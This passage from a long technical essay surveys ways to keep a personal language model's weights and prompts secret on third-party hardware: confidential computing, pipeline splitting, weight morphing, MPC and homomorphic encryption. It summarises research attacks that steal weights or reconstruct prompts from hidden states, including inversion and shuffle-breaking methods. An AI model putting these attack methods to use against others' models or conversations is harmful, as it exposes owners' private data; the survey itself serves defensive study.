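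The Ritual engineer argues that a network with an invitation list isn't really decentralised, because whoever keeps the list controls the network. A commenter objects that open admission lets one party register hundreds of machines, so a group that votes on newcomers could end up with more independent members. The commenter has the better argument for secrecy, because a key service run by five universities that vet one another protects an owner better than one run by a thousand anonymous nodes, as long as the universities are independent.

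The engineer would like a network whose machines are in several countries, are hosted by different companies, and have endorsements that a smart contract can check. No such network existed in mid-2026.

### When a government gives the order

A court or an agency can find a host that has a name and an address. The Ritual engineer's main example is the national security letter, a US government demand for records that forbids the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023.

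That figure counts demands for records. Changing a hypervisor or handing over a chip's secret keys would be a much larger step, and the engineer cites no order that required either. The possibilities rest on very different evidence:

| What an order might obtain | From whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted disk, network traffic and billing records | Cloud operator | The operator handles all of these in the ordinary course of business |
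| Readable memory, through altered firmware or hardware tables | Cloud operator | Researchers have demonstrated the method with hardware tables |
| The machine's certification key, through the memory bus | Cloud operator | Researchers have demonstrated the method |
| The root keys of individual processors | Intel or AMD | The engineer's conjecture that the makers keep copies |

The engineer reasons that neither a cloud operator nor a chipmaker could defeat a TEE alone, but that a government with power over both could. This seems to underestimate cloud operators. The same survey concludes that Google could put a back door into any customer's TEE through the start-up firmware. A cloud operator also has all the physical access needed to attack the memory bus. A government might therefore be able to defeat a TEE by ordering only the operator to help.

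Running copies of the model in several countries makes the weights easier for a government to obtain, just as extra machines harm secrecy in general. If five hosts in five countries each hold the weights, a government needs power over only one of them. Using several countries helps when the machines in each hold only a share of the secret. If the owner's five key-service members are in five countries and three must cooperate to release the disk key, no single government can force them to release it. A government can still go to the one host that is running the model, where the weights are already decrypted. The remedy is to keep the data divided during the computation too, which slows the computation and adds network traffic.

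Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple, thinks this criticism assumes the wrong goal. In her view, no barrier can remove the host from the parties a customer must trust. She considers confidential computing worthwhile because it makes "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A provider that ordered its staff to steal from customers would also risk its entire business, since any of them could reveal the order.

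Her argument is strongest for routine demands. A provider that cannot read a customer's memory cannot hand it over in readable form, and it would need engineers to build a tool to change that, any of whom might object or leak. The argument is weaker when an agency badly wants one person's data and will pay for the work. The engineer adds that the argument depends on a particular company under a particular legal system. An anonymous operator on Targon or Chutes has no multi-billion-dollar business to protect, so an owner who rents from one can't count on the same restraint.

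## Dividing the model among machines

A host that runs the whole model holds all its weights in readable form. But a language model can be split among machines because its layers run one after another. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and passes a new list to the next layer. Pipeline division gives each machine a consecutive run of layers. If the example model has 32 layers, four nodes can take eight each, or about 4 GB of weights, and no node holds the full 16 GB.

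### From one node to the next

Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, describe a network in which volunteers run large public models this way. The user's computer and the nodes produce each token as follows:

1. The user's computer looks up the starting numbers for the prompt's tokens in a table that it keeps locally.
2. It sends those numbers through a chain of nodes that together hold all the layers.
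3. It receives the hidden states from the last layer, chooses the next token, and sends that token through the chain in turn.

Each node stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens. The user's computer also keeps a copy of everything it has sent, so that if a node drops out, it can bring a replacement up to date.

The nodes exchange little data, because the weights stay where they are and only hidden states move between machines. In Llama 2 7B, which is close in size to the example model, the hidden state for each token is 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB at 16 bits each. *Parallax* (2025), which describes a later system, gives this low traffic as the main advantage of pipelines over other ways of dividing a model.

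Delay matters more than bandwidth. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 12 simulated servers. Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made no difference to the speed on short sequences, but raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 reduced it from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second. On 14 real servers in Europe and North America, they got 0.83 tokens per second, still more than four times as fast as one powerful GPU that kept reloading layers from ordinary memory. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes BloomBee, which processes up to 1.76 times as much text as Petals and a similar system, but its designers intend it for work that can wait.

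The example model fits on one GPU, so its owner would divide it only for secrecy, and doing so would make it slower. A chain of four nodes has five network hops, counting those to and from her laptop. At 50 milliseconds per hop, each token takes at least a quarter of a second, so text appears a little more slowly than people read.

### Collecting the parts

If the owner picks four hosts and never moves the parts, a thief needs the parts from all four. If each host has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all four are is about 6 in a million, against 5% for a single host. But the model is available less often. If each host is offline 5% of the time, the chain is broken 19% of the time. Spare copies of each part would fix that, but would also give a thief more places to steal it from.

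Networks that let machines come and go lose much of this protection. On Petals, a new server takes whichever layers have the least capacity, and servers switch layers when the load changes. An attacker could join, copy a part, leave, and rejoin under another name to copy another, and the earlier copies would still be usable. If the network assigned one of four parts at random each time, the attacker would need about eight attempts on average to collect the whole model, or about 22 if there were eight parts.

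Petals uses public weights, so they don't need protection from theft. Its servers hold the original layers and never change them, while the user's computer holds whatever the user has trained, such as adapters or extra vectors placed before the prompt. Keeping private weights on the owner's computer is probably the simplest defence against weight theft when they are that small, but it doesn't help if fine-tuning has changed every layer.

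### Making stolen parts incompatible

Long's 2024 paper on decentralised models left open how to keep participants from extracting the weights. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose changing the weights regularly so that parts copied at different times don't fit together. Their company, Pluralis Research, needs this protection because participants can't earn money from a shared model that any of them can copy.

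The change uses a random invertible matrix M, a square grid of numbers whose effect another matrix, its inverse, can undo. At each change, or morphing step, two neighbouring nodes do the following:

1. Node A draws M at random, computes the inverse, and sends both to node B.
2. Node A multiplies the last weights of its part by M.
3. Node B multiplies the first weights of its part by the inverse.
4. Both nodes delete M and the inverse.

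In a small example, each part has four weights, arranged in two rows, and the input is (1, 2). Node A's rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Applying its weights multiplies the first row by 1 and the second by 2, then adds the results, which gives 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2). M has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so its inverse has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Node A's weights | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) and (−1, 1) |
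| Hidden state that A sends to B | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Node B's weights | (2, 1) and (0, 1) | (0, −1) and (2, 1) |
| Output | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |

The output is the same because the inverse cancels M. A thief who copied A's weights before the change and B's weights after it would get 3 × (0, −1) + 2 × (2, 1) = (4, −1), which is wrong.

The thief could correct this with M, which a node sees while it takes part in a morphing step. Someone who held neighbouring parts in consecutive steps could therefore align them, so the network makes newcomers wait two steps before they receive a part. After several steps, a thief needs the product of all the matrices in between, and the nodes have deleted those matrices.

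In real language models, most layers add their input to their output. The input and output are disguised with different random matrices, so the layer needs an extra matrix to convert between the two disguises. This complicates the scheme but also helps it, because the extra matrix depends on the random matrices on both sides and so ties each part to both of its neighbours.

### The chance of collecting a matching set

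Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker collects a usable set of parts. Their formulas use four symbols:

- p is the share of the network's nodes that the attacker controls.
- R is the number of copies of each part running at once.
- S is the number of parts.
- T is the number of time steps during which the attacker takes part.

Without morphing: about (pRT)^S

With morphing: about (T − 2)(3pR)^S

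The attacker's chance of receiving a given part in a given step is about pR. Without morphing, the attacker can collect each of the S parts in any of the T steps. With morphing, the attacker must collect all S parts within one of the T − 2 periods of three consecutive steps, because only neighbouring steps can be aligned.

If p = 0.01, R = 4, S = 8 and T = 1,000, the formula without morphing gives 40⁸, or more than 6 trillion. The approximation is invalid here because a probability can't exceed 1, but the exact version of the formula shows that extraction is practically certain. With morphing, the chance of extraction is 998 × 0.12⁸, or about 0.00004.

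In the tests, however, morphing happened every 30 seconds, so the 1,000 steps cover little more than eight hours. A year has about a million steps, which raises the exact figure to about 3%. The formula assumes that the network reassigns its nodes at every step, but Long and colleagues recommend leaving nodes where they are, which should make the real risk lower. The protection depends on tying each part to both neighbours at once. If each part had to match its neighbours only one at a time, extraction would again be practically certain within the first 1,000 steps.

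Small networks gain much less. Suppose the attacker controls a quarter of the nodes (p = 0.25), and the network runs one copy (R = 1) of each of four parts (S = 4). The approximations don't work for such a large p, so these figures come from the exact formulas:

| Steps | Time at 30 seconds each | Extraction without morphing | Extraction with morphing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes | 79% | 61% |
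| 30 | 15 minutes | 99.9% | 96% |

The values in the last column are somewhat too high because the formula treats overlapping periods as independent. Even without that assumption, the attacker would almost certainly succeed within an hour.

### The cost of morphing and of undoing it

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 morphing steps to two small public models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. At 32-bit precision, the models predicted text as well as before. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. This did not happen when each node kept a high-precision copy of its weights on disk and made a new 16-bit version from it after every step.

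Morphing every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory. During training, morphing added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to memory. The team simulated the network on one machine, so a real network could have different overheads.

They also tested what a thief could do with a complete but mismatched set of layers, by joining layers of Llama 3.2 1B that each came from a different time. The resulting model predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. Retraining it to a moderate standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to that standard, and reaching a higher standard took about 80%. The expense would deter almost any thief if the original model had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

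### A model with one owner

The 60% figure means much less for a personal model built on a public one, because the thief already has most of the weights. If node A's original weights in the small example are public, a thief who sees the changed weights can work out M, because it is the only matrix that turns (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Fine-tuning shifts the original weights a little, so the thief would get only an estimate of M, but real weight matrices have thousands of rows from which to make that estimate.

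Long and colleagues did not test this attack. The closest evidence comes from systems that disguise weights inside a TEE before sending them to an ordinary GPU. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked several such systems that change their disguise regularly. They lined up several disguised versions of a private model, compared them with its public base, and trained the result on a small amount of data from the private model's task. The copies performed about as well as the originals. Those systems reorder, rescale or mask the weights, which is simpler than multiplying them by a full random matrix, so the result may not apply directly here. It does show that changing the disguise often isn't enough when the attacker roughly knows the original weights.

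A thief can also exploit repeated text. If the same text passes between two nodes before and after a series of changes, the two sets of hidden states differ only by the product of the matrices in between. A thief with enough hidden states from both sets can solve for that product. Long and colleagues consider this impractical on a busy network, where inputs vary and other nodes can spot an attacker who sends false data to force a match. But a personal model that processes the same instructions and letters before every answer would supply matching data without any interference from the attacker.

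The method also assumes that no participant has the resources to hold every part at once. This assumption is reasonable for a very large model but not for one that fits on a single GPU. An attacker could register enough nodes to receive all the parts in the same step, while they are still compatible.

An owner would therefore do better to choose a few independent hosts and leave each part of the model on the same host. She can also inspect her own complete copy. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights of a model that exists only on their network, which makes the No-Off problem worse.

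### Recovering prompts from hidden states

Dividing the weights does not hide the conversation from the nodes. Every node receives the hidden states for the whole prompt, and for the answer too, because each new token goes back through the chain. When a node drops out of a Petals chain, its replacement receives the hidden states for the conversation so far.

In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) measured how much a node can learn from them. They set up a Petals-style network and tested Phi-3.5, Llama 3.2, GPT-2 and BERT. Their attacker runs some of the layers, follows the protocol, and knows nothing about the layers on other machines.

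The attack works because a token's hidden state depends mostly on that token and much less on the ones before it. When the researchers changed "dog" to "cat" in a sentence, the hidden state at that word changed sharply, while those at later words barely moved. The attacker can therefore send known text through the network, record the hidden states that reach the attacker's own node, and train a small program to name the token behind each one. The researchers tried this with three levels of resources:

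| What the attacker has | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| Unlimited queries, and text similar to the victim's | Over 90% at every layer tested |
| Unlimited queries, but only unrelated text | Over 90% in most tests |
| Few queries and no sample text | Typically over 50%, but far less in late layers |

An attacker who trains on unrelated text recovers fewer tokens because that text lacks some of the victim's words. A program trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of tokens from other Wikipedia text at one GPT-2 layer but only 61% from a set of questions. Luo and colleagues covered the missing tokens by sending random sequences that ended in them, which took about 30 times as many queries. With these extra queries, the attacker recovered between 81% and 98% of tokens from prompts containing names and dates, depending on the model and layer. The attacker with few queries matched each hidden state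 to the nearest known one and used a language model to fill the gaps. The researchers estimate that recovering even 40% of tokens is enough to reveal a prompt's main ideas.

An attacker who has the model's weights can even recover the exact prompt from the hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states. Its algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs the prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until one reproduces the observed hidden state.

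Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested their own, slower method on GPT-2's last layer, using prompts of 10 tokens. It recovered 66.9% of prompts perfectly at its standard setting and 97.5% when it checked more candidates for each token. Its errors were mostly in common words such as prepositions, and it nearly always recovered the words that carried the meaning. In the same comparison, SIPIT recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower method took at least 17.8. The study covers only short prompts and one small, old model, but its result agrees with the proof.

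A personal model is somewhat harder to attack. The owner can refuse queries from strangers, which rules out the training step that Luo and colleagues used, and a node has only its own share of the weights. But if the model comes from a public base, the node's operator can run a copy of that base and train the attack on it. Fine-tuning probably doesn't change the hidden states enough to stop the attack from working on the personal model.

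She could also run the first few layers on her own laptop, as in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), which divides a model between one trusted device and one cloud server. This helps mainly against attackers with few queries, since the best-equipped attacker tested recovered over 90% of tokens even from late layers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) presents another attack, which still worked against the defences its designers tried. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, add small modules that strip information from the hidden states before they leave the user's device. They report that this reduces attack success by up to 35% compared with earlier defences, but much of the prompt is still exposed.

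### Disguising the hidden states

Morphing disguises hidden states as well as weights, but Long and colleagues did not test whether it protects prompts. Other researchers have designed disguises for that purpose. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) rotates the hidden states with a secret matrix and adjusts the model to compute on the rotated numbers. An attacker must then work out the rotation before looking up tokens, though the paper offers no cryptographic guarantee that this is infeasible. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) also replaces each token with another according to a secret list and adds noise to the weights.

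An attack from November 2026 shows the risk of using the same disguise for many requests. It targets KV-Cloak, which protects the intermediate results that a runtime stores for earlier tokens. KV-Cloak combines fixed secret matrices with a fresh random shuffle of every block of tokens. Its designers relied on the number of possible orders, which is about 21 trillion for a block of 16 tokens.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, defeated the shuffle by sending a prompt that repeats a single token. The rows in each block are then identical except for one marker that KV-Cloak adds, so shuffling can produce only 16 results instead of 21 trillion. Comparing these results revealed the fixed secrets, which the researchers then used on other people's blocks. They recovered every token in 3,000 real prompts, though not the order within each block, and a language model restored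 most of the meaning. The attacker must be able to send prompts under the same secrets as the victim, and replacing the secrets made the attacker start again.

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) describes a method designed for a TEE that sends heavy multiplications to an ordinary GPU. GELO mixes the hidden states of different tokens, rather than the numbers inside each hidden state, and uses a new secret for every batch.

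Suppose two tokens have the hidden states (3, 2) and (1, 4). The TEE chooses a random mixture and sends the GPU 2 × (3, 2) + (1, 4) = (7, 8) and (3, 2) + (1, 4) = (4, 6). The GPU multiplies both by the model's weights and returns the results. The TEE subtracts the second result from the first to get the answer for the first token, and subtracts the first result from twice the second to get the answer for the second token. It then discards the mixture.

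The fastest kind of mixing preserves some statistics of the original numbers. Belikov and Fedotov hide these by adding "shield" vectors, random rows that make up about 5% of the batch and are up to ten times as large as real ones. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, the model's outputs at 32-bit precision were the same with GELO as without it, and at 16-bit precision its first choice of token matched at least 98.8% of the time.

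They then tried to undo the mixing. With weak shields, standard methods for separating mixed signals recovered the most exposed hidden states almost exactly. With strong shields, even the best recoveries bore little resemblance to the originals. Attacks using a trained model had more mixed results:

- One model tried to tell which texts were in a batch. A shield setting that cut its success to 7%, about the level of chance, when it compared one kind of text summary left it at 54% with another kind.
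- Another model tried to recover individual hidden states. It did no better than chance when the batch mixed dozens of short texts. When the batch held 64 tokens from each of four texts, it put 27% to 44% of its probability on the right answers, although some other tests with few texts stayed near chance.

Belikov and Fedotov conclude that most of the protection comes from mixing many texts, and they recommend combining requests from several users. A personal model usually has one user with one prompt, so it would lose much of that protection.

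GELO also assumes that the TEE is secure and that the operator reads data but does not alter it. GELO describes its argument as "not a cryptographic proof". It is meant for public models, so it gives the GPU the weights for these multiplications undisguised. If the model were private, the operator could copy those weights.

The mixing made the multiplications 20% to 30% slower for most batch sizes. In a working prototype that sent data between GPUs, throughput fell from 3,679 to 669 tokens per second, mostly because of the time spent moving data. According to the paper, better engineering should recover much of the lost speed. GELO could suit a large service with too few confidential GPUs, but the example model fits on a single confidential GPU, where full protection slows it by only 4% to 8% and also covers the weights.

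## Computing on encrypted or secret-shared data

Disguising weights or hidden states protects them only until somebody finds a way to undo the disguise. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) give stronger guarantees. In MPC, several servers compute on random-looking shares and learn nothing about the data unless they pool their shares. In FHE, a single server computes on encrypted numbers that only the owner can decrypt. Researchers have run 8-billion-parameter models with both methods, but hundreds or thousands of times more slowly than on an ordinary GPU.

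### Multiplying numbers that no server can see

Many MPC systems use shares that simply add up to the secret, which is simpler than Shamir's scheme. In this small example, only the last digit of every result counts. The owner's prompt contains the number 2, and one weight of her model is 4. She splits 2 into 7 and 5, because 7 + 5 = 12, which ends in 2. She splits 4 into 9 and 5. Server A receives 7 and 9, and server B receives 5 and 5. On its own, each share is a random digit that fits every possible secret equally well.

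The servers can add without exchanging messages. Server A computes 7 + 9 = 16 and keeps the last digit, 6. Server B computes 5 + 5 = 10 and keeps 0. Their results add up to 6, which is 2 + 4.

Multiplication takes more work, because the product depends on combining A's shares with B's. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. A dealer prepares the triple in advance and splits it like the other numbers. Here a = 3, b = 6 and c = 8, the last digit of 18. Server A's shares of a, b and c are 8, 2 and 1, and server B's are 5, 4 and 7.

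1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of the prompt number, and its share of b from its share of the weight. Server A gets 9 and 7, and server B gets 0 and 1.
2. The servers exchange these results and add them up. They get 9 and 8, which are the last-digit versions of 2 − 3 and 4 − 6.
3. Each server adds its share of c, 9 times its share of b, and 8 times its share of a. Server A also adds 9 × 8. Server A gets 1 + 18 + 64 + 72 = 155 and keeps 5. Server B gets 7 + 36 + 40 = 83 and keeps 3.
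4. The results add up to 8, which is 2 × 4.

Both servers saw the numbers 9 and 8, but these reveal nothing, because a and b were random. The servers have to use fresh random numbers every time. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out in *FuseFSS* that if the same random number masked two secrets, the difference between the published values would equal the difference between the secrets.

A language model therefore uses up a large amount of prepared material. When Ma and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on a 64-token text with two servers, it took 10.6 seconds and consumed 160 GB of single-use material, ten times the size of the model.

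### Why softmax is expensive

On an ordinary GPU, most of the work is matrix multiplication. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and explain that with cryptography, most of the work is in the other steps. The servers can multiply whole matrices with one exchange of messages, but other steps take many exchanges.

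The best-known example is softmax, which a language model uses to calculate how strongly each token should attend to the others. It turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using exponentials and a division. The runtime usually finds the largest score first to prevent overflow. The servers can't see the scores, so even comparing two of them requires a small protocol. They approximate the exponential with several simple curves, each for a different range, and have to pick the right curve without learning which one they picked.

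FuseFSS speeds this up with function secret sharing. The servers publish a number with a random mask added. Each server then applies a one-time key to the masked number to get its share of the answer to a question such as "is the hidden number below 5?" On BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, softmax took 160 milliseconds, down from 356 with an earlier system, Sigma, and the whole run took 1.15 seconds, down from 1.61. Softmax and similar steps still took 42% of the total time, and nearly half of the softmax time was spent finding the largest score.

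Distance between the servers adds delay. Ma and colleagues estimate that the same BERT run would take 9.9 seconds over a 400 MB-per-second network with a 4-millisecond delay. An owner who wants independent operators will probably have to accept such delays, since two servers in one building are more likely to share an operator or landlord.

### When servers collude or cheat

If servers A and B combine their shares, they can recover both the prompt (7 + 5) and the weight (9 + 5). If each operator has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.25%, compared with 5% for a single host. As with key shares, the owner would see no sign of the theft.

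The dealer also poses a risk because it knows every mask. A dishonest dealer needs the help of only one server to unmask the published values, so any two of the three parties can recover the data. Assuming the same 5% risk for each party, the chance of this happening is 0.7%. The owner could be the dealer herself, but sending 160 GB over a 100-megabit home connection would take about three and a half hours for each run.

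Most of these systems also assume that every server follows the protocol. Das and colleagues count 55 of the 62 that make this assumption and only four that protect against servers that deviate from the protocol. In the example, server B could add 1 to its final share and return 4 instead of 3. The owner would then get 9 instead of 8 and have no way to notice. A server can also prevent the run from finishing by refusing to send data, though the data stays private, according to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025).

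Some protocols withstand cheating, such as the three-server protocol for large models in *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025). This protection slows computation, however. *SMASH*, which describes another such system, says that earlier ones suffer a "performance collapse" with large models, mainly because of the network traffic that softmax and similar steps create. The faster protocols rely on good behaviour, which the owner of a personal model cannot expect from anonymous hosts.

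### Computing on ciphertexts

FHE doesn't need a second operator. THEMIS, the system described in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses the usual arrangement. The user's computer splits the prompt into tokens, looks up their embeddings, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server runs the model on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted result, which only the user's computer has the secret key to decrypt.

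The server also needs evaluation keys, which let it multiply and rearrange encrypted numbers but not decrypt them. These keys typically take up 10 to 50 GB (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Cerium*). Sending them once over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take between 13 minutes and just over an hour.

Most recent systems use an encryption scheme called CKKS, which packs many numbers into one ciphertext. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) packs 32,768. The server can add or multiply all of them at once, or rotate them so that each moves to a different position, but it can't pick out a single number. It has to build every other calculation from these operations.

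Take the small matrix from the section on dividing the model, with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which turns (1, 2) into (3, 2). One ciphertext holds (1, 2), and the server can read the weights:

1. The server multiplies the ciphertext by the matrix's main diagonal, (1, 1). The result holds (1, 2).
2. It rotates the original ciphertext, which now holds (2, 1), and multiplies it by the remaining weights, (1, 0). The result holds (2, 0).
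3. It adds the two results. The sum holds (3, 2).

Because rotations are slow, much of the research is on arranging the numbers so that the computation needs fewer rotations. For a matrix 4,096 numbers wide, Yu and colleagues cut the rotations from 252 to 52, and the time on an ordinary processor from 26 to 1.3 seconds.

### Noise and bootstrapping

CKKS hides each number partly by adding a small random error, which grows with every multiplication. Suppose the system stores 2.5 as 2,500 and 3 as 3,000, and the errors change these to 2,502 and 3,003. The product is 7,513,506, which the server divides by 1,000 to restore the original scale. The result is 7,514, which represents 7.514 instead of the correct 7.5.

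Each such division also uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for large numbers. Yu and colleagues' ciphertexts allow at most 13 multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh them, a step called bootstrapping. The server runs the steps of decryption on data that is still encrypted, which produces a ciphertext with new capacity instead of a readable number.

Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 of these refreshes to process one 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B. In Yu and colleagues' system, refreshes take up 59% of the time needed to generate a token.

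Softmax is hard to compute here too, because CKKS can't calculate exponentials or divide. The server replaces such functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. A polynomial is accurate only over a limited range of inputs, and a wider range takes more multiplications. Fan and colleagues choose the ranges by running the model on sample text, then add safety margins. The owner of a fine-tuned model would probably have to repeat this work for her own weights. Careful approximation loses little accuracy. Yu and colleagues' polynomial version of Llama 3 8B predicted text as well as the original.

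Converting weights into the packed form in advance saves time but takes up far more memory. In *AEGIS* (2026), it reduced one step of a BERT model from 354 to 270 seconds. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 8B would need 112 TB in this form, 7,000 times its normal size. Their software can store the packed weights in about a hundredth of that space because the weights repeat in a regular pattern.

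### Measured times

Some systems combine FHE and MPC to avoid bootstrapping. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses FHE for matrix multiplication and MPC for softmax and similar steps. The user's computer is one of the two parties, so it must exchange messages with the server throughout the run.

The other two systems in the comparison are *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which automatically divides FHE work among GPUs, and *Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which uses MPC with three servers. In the table, a "curious" party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can.

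| System | Task | Hardware | Time | Data sent | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS, by Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 64-token input | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 10.6 s, after preparation | 160 GB of prepared material, plus messages | One of two curious servers, no collusion |
| Puma, by Dong and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, one new token | Three servers on a 20-gigabit network | 164 s | 2.1 GB | Curious servers, no collusion |
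| EncFormer, by Zhu and colleagues | BERT and GPT-2 | GPUs | 2.1 times faster than BumbleBee, an earlier hybrid | 2.6 times less than BumbleBee | Curious user or server |
| THEMIS, by Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128-token input | One H100 | 366 s | Keys once, then prompt and result | Curious server |
| Cerium, by Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128-token input | One H100 | 370 s | Keys once, then prompt and result | Curious server |
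| Cerium | The same | Eight B200s | 43 s | The same | The same |
| TurboFHE, by You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128-token input | One H100 | 94.5 s | Keys once, then prompt and result | Curious server |
| TurboFHE | The same | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | The same | The same |
| Cachemir, by Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one new token | One A100 | 97 s | Keys once, then prompt and result | Curious server |

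Jayashankar and colleagues report that, without encryption, one H100 processes the 128-token prompt in about 0.03 seconds, so Cerium takes about 12,000 times as long and TurboFHE about 3,000 times. Confidential mode slows an H100 by only 4% to 8%.

The times for THEMIS, Cerium and TurboFHE cover only reading a prompt of roughly 100 English words. The model then has to generate its answer one token at a time. Cachemir, by Yu and colleagues, stores its results for earlier tokens in encrypted form so that it doesn't have to process those tokens again for each new one. Even so, at 97 seconds per token, an answer of 130 tokens, or about 100 words, would take three and a half hours. Almost any laptop with enough memory for the model would generate it faster without encryption. The 97 seconds is a sum of separately timed parts, not a measurement of one complete run.

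Attention compares every token in a prompt with the others, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, avoid attention by using Mamba, a kind of model whose work grows only in proportion to the length. They processed 2,048 tokens with a 12-layer Mamba model in 77 minutes on one A100. An owner who has already fine-tuned a Llama model would have to start again with a Mamba model to use this method.

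Chrapek et al. concluded in 2025 that TEEs were the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs. That still seems right for conversation with an 8-billion-parameter model, but FHE can be practical for small models. BERT-base ran under FHE in 15 seconds on one H100 (You et al.), which would be fast enough to sort a day's messages overnight.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

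Das and colleagues checked whether the published results of the 62 systems in their study could be compared fairly. They examined every pair on eight points, including the attacker assumed, changes to the model, the network, and which parts of the work were timed. Only one of the 1,891 pairs passed. In that pair, one team had reimplemented the other's system, but only one of the two papers counts the work done on the user's computer.

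The most common conflict, in 1,422 pairs, was that the systems assumed different attackers or numbers of parties. In 999 pairs, the systems differed in how far they had changed or approximated the model. Batching can mislead a personal model's owner even more. The published time for NEXUS, an FHE system, is 52 seconds per token, but this applies only when it handles 32 requests together. Das and colleagues put the time for a single request at about 28 minutes per token.

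Even the table's three results for a single H100 should be compared with care. In the table, TurboFHE is almost four times as fast as Cerium, but when You and colleagues ran Cerium's encrypted version of Llama on both systems, using two to eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, TurboFHE was only 1.14 to 1.24 times as fast. Most of the gap in the table therefore probably comes from TurboFHE's more efficient way of expressing the model in encrypted arithmetic, which Cerium might also be able to run.

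The analysis is more useful for its broad finding that cryptographic protection adds three to five orders of magnitude of overhead. It projects that a 70-billion-parameter model would take between two minutes and several hours per token. Since 2024, nobody in the survey has run a conventional model of more than 13 billion parameters with full cryptographic protection.

### Hiding the weights as well

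The FHE results above all assume that the server can read the weights, and Fan and colleagues state explicitly that they don't protect the weights. That assumption suits a company that runs its own model for customers. But if the owner of a personal model runs it on someone else's server, the operator could copy her 16 GB of weights on the first day, however well her prompts were encrypted.

Das and colleagues count 49 systems that protect both the input and the model, but by "model privacy" they mean hiding the server's weights from the user, because most research assumes that the server's operator owns the model. The owner of a personal model needs to hide the weights from the server instead.

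*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a system in which the user's computer decrypts the intermediate numbers before every nonlinear step. A determined user could work out the weights from these numbers, which would be a serious flaw for a company but doesn't matter to someone who owns the model. The server could still copy the owner's weights, though, because it stores them unencrypted. Processing one encrypted example took 1.86 hours on an A100-class GPU, excluding network delays.

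In principle, the owner could encrypt her weights with the same key as her prompts. The server would then have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts throughout, which takes substantially more computation than the other operations, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). She would also lose Cerium's hundredfold compression, because encrypted weights have no regular pattern. A ciphertext is twice the size of the unencrypted form, so with the same layout the model could need more than 200 TB. A layout designed for encrypted weights could be much smaller, but would still have to hold 8 billion encrypted numbers.

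*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses encrypted weights for a narrower purpose, which is to hide how a mixture-of-experts model routes its input. These models send each token to one of several sub-networks, and a server that sees which one is used learns something about the token. In SecMoE, the server combines all the sub-networks' weights with an encrypted selection and obtains the chosen weights in encrypted form. Each multiplication then takes more computation, but the server doesn't have to run every sub-network. When the team made a model 63 times larger, the running time rose 15-fold. The server still has readable copies of all the weights, so the method doesn't stop theft.

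If only a small adapter is private, the server could use unencrypted weights for the public base and encrypted weights for the adapter. The encryption overhead would then apply only to the adapter. None of the systems in the table works this way.

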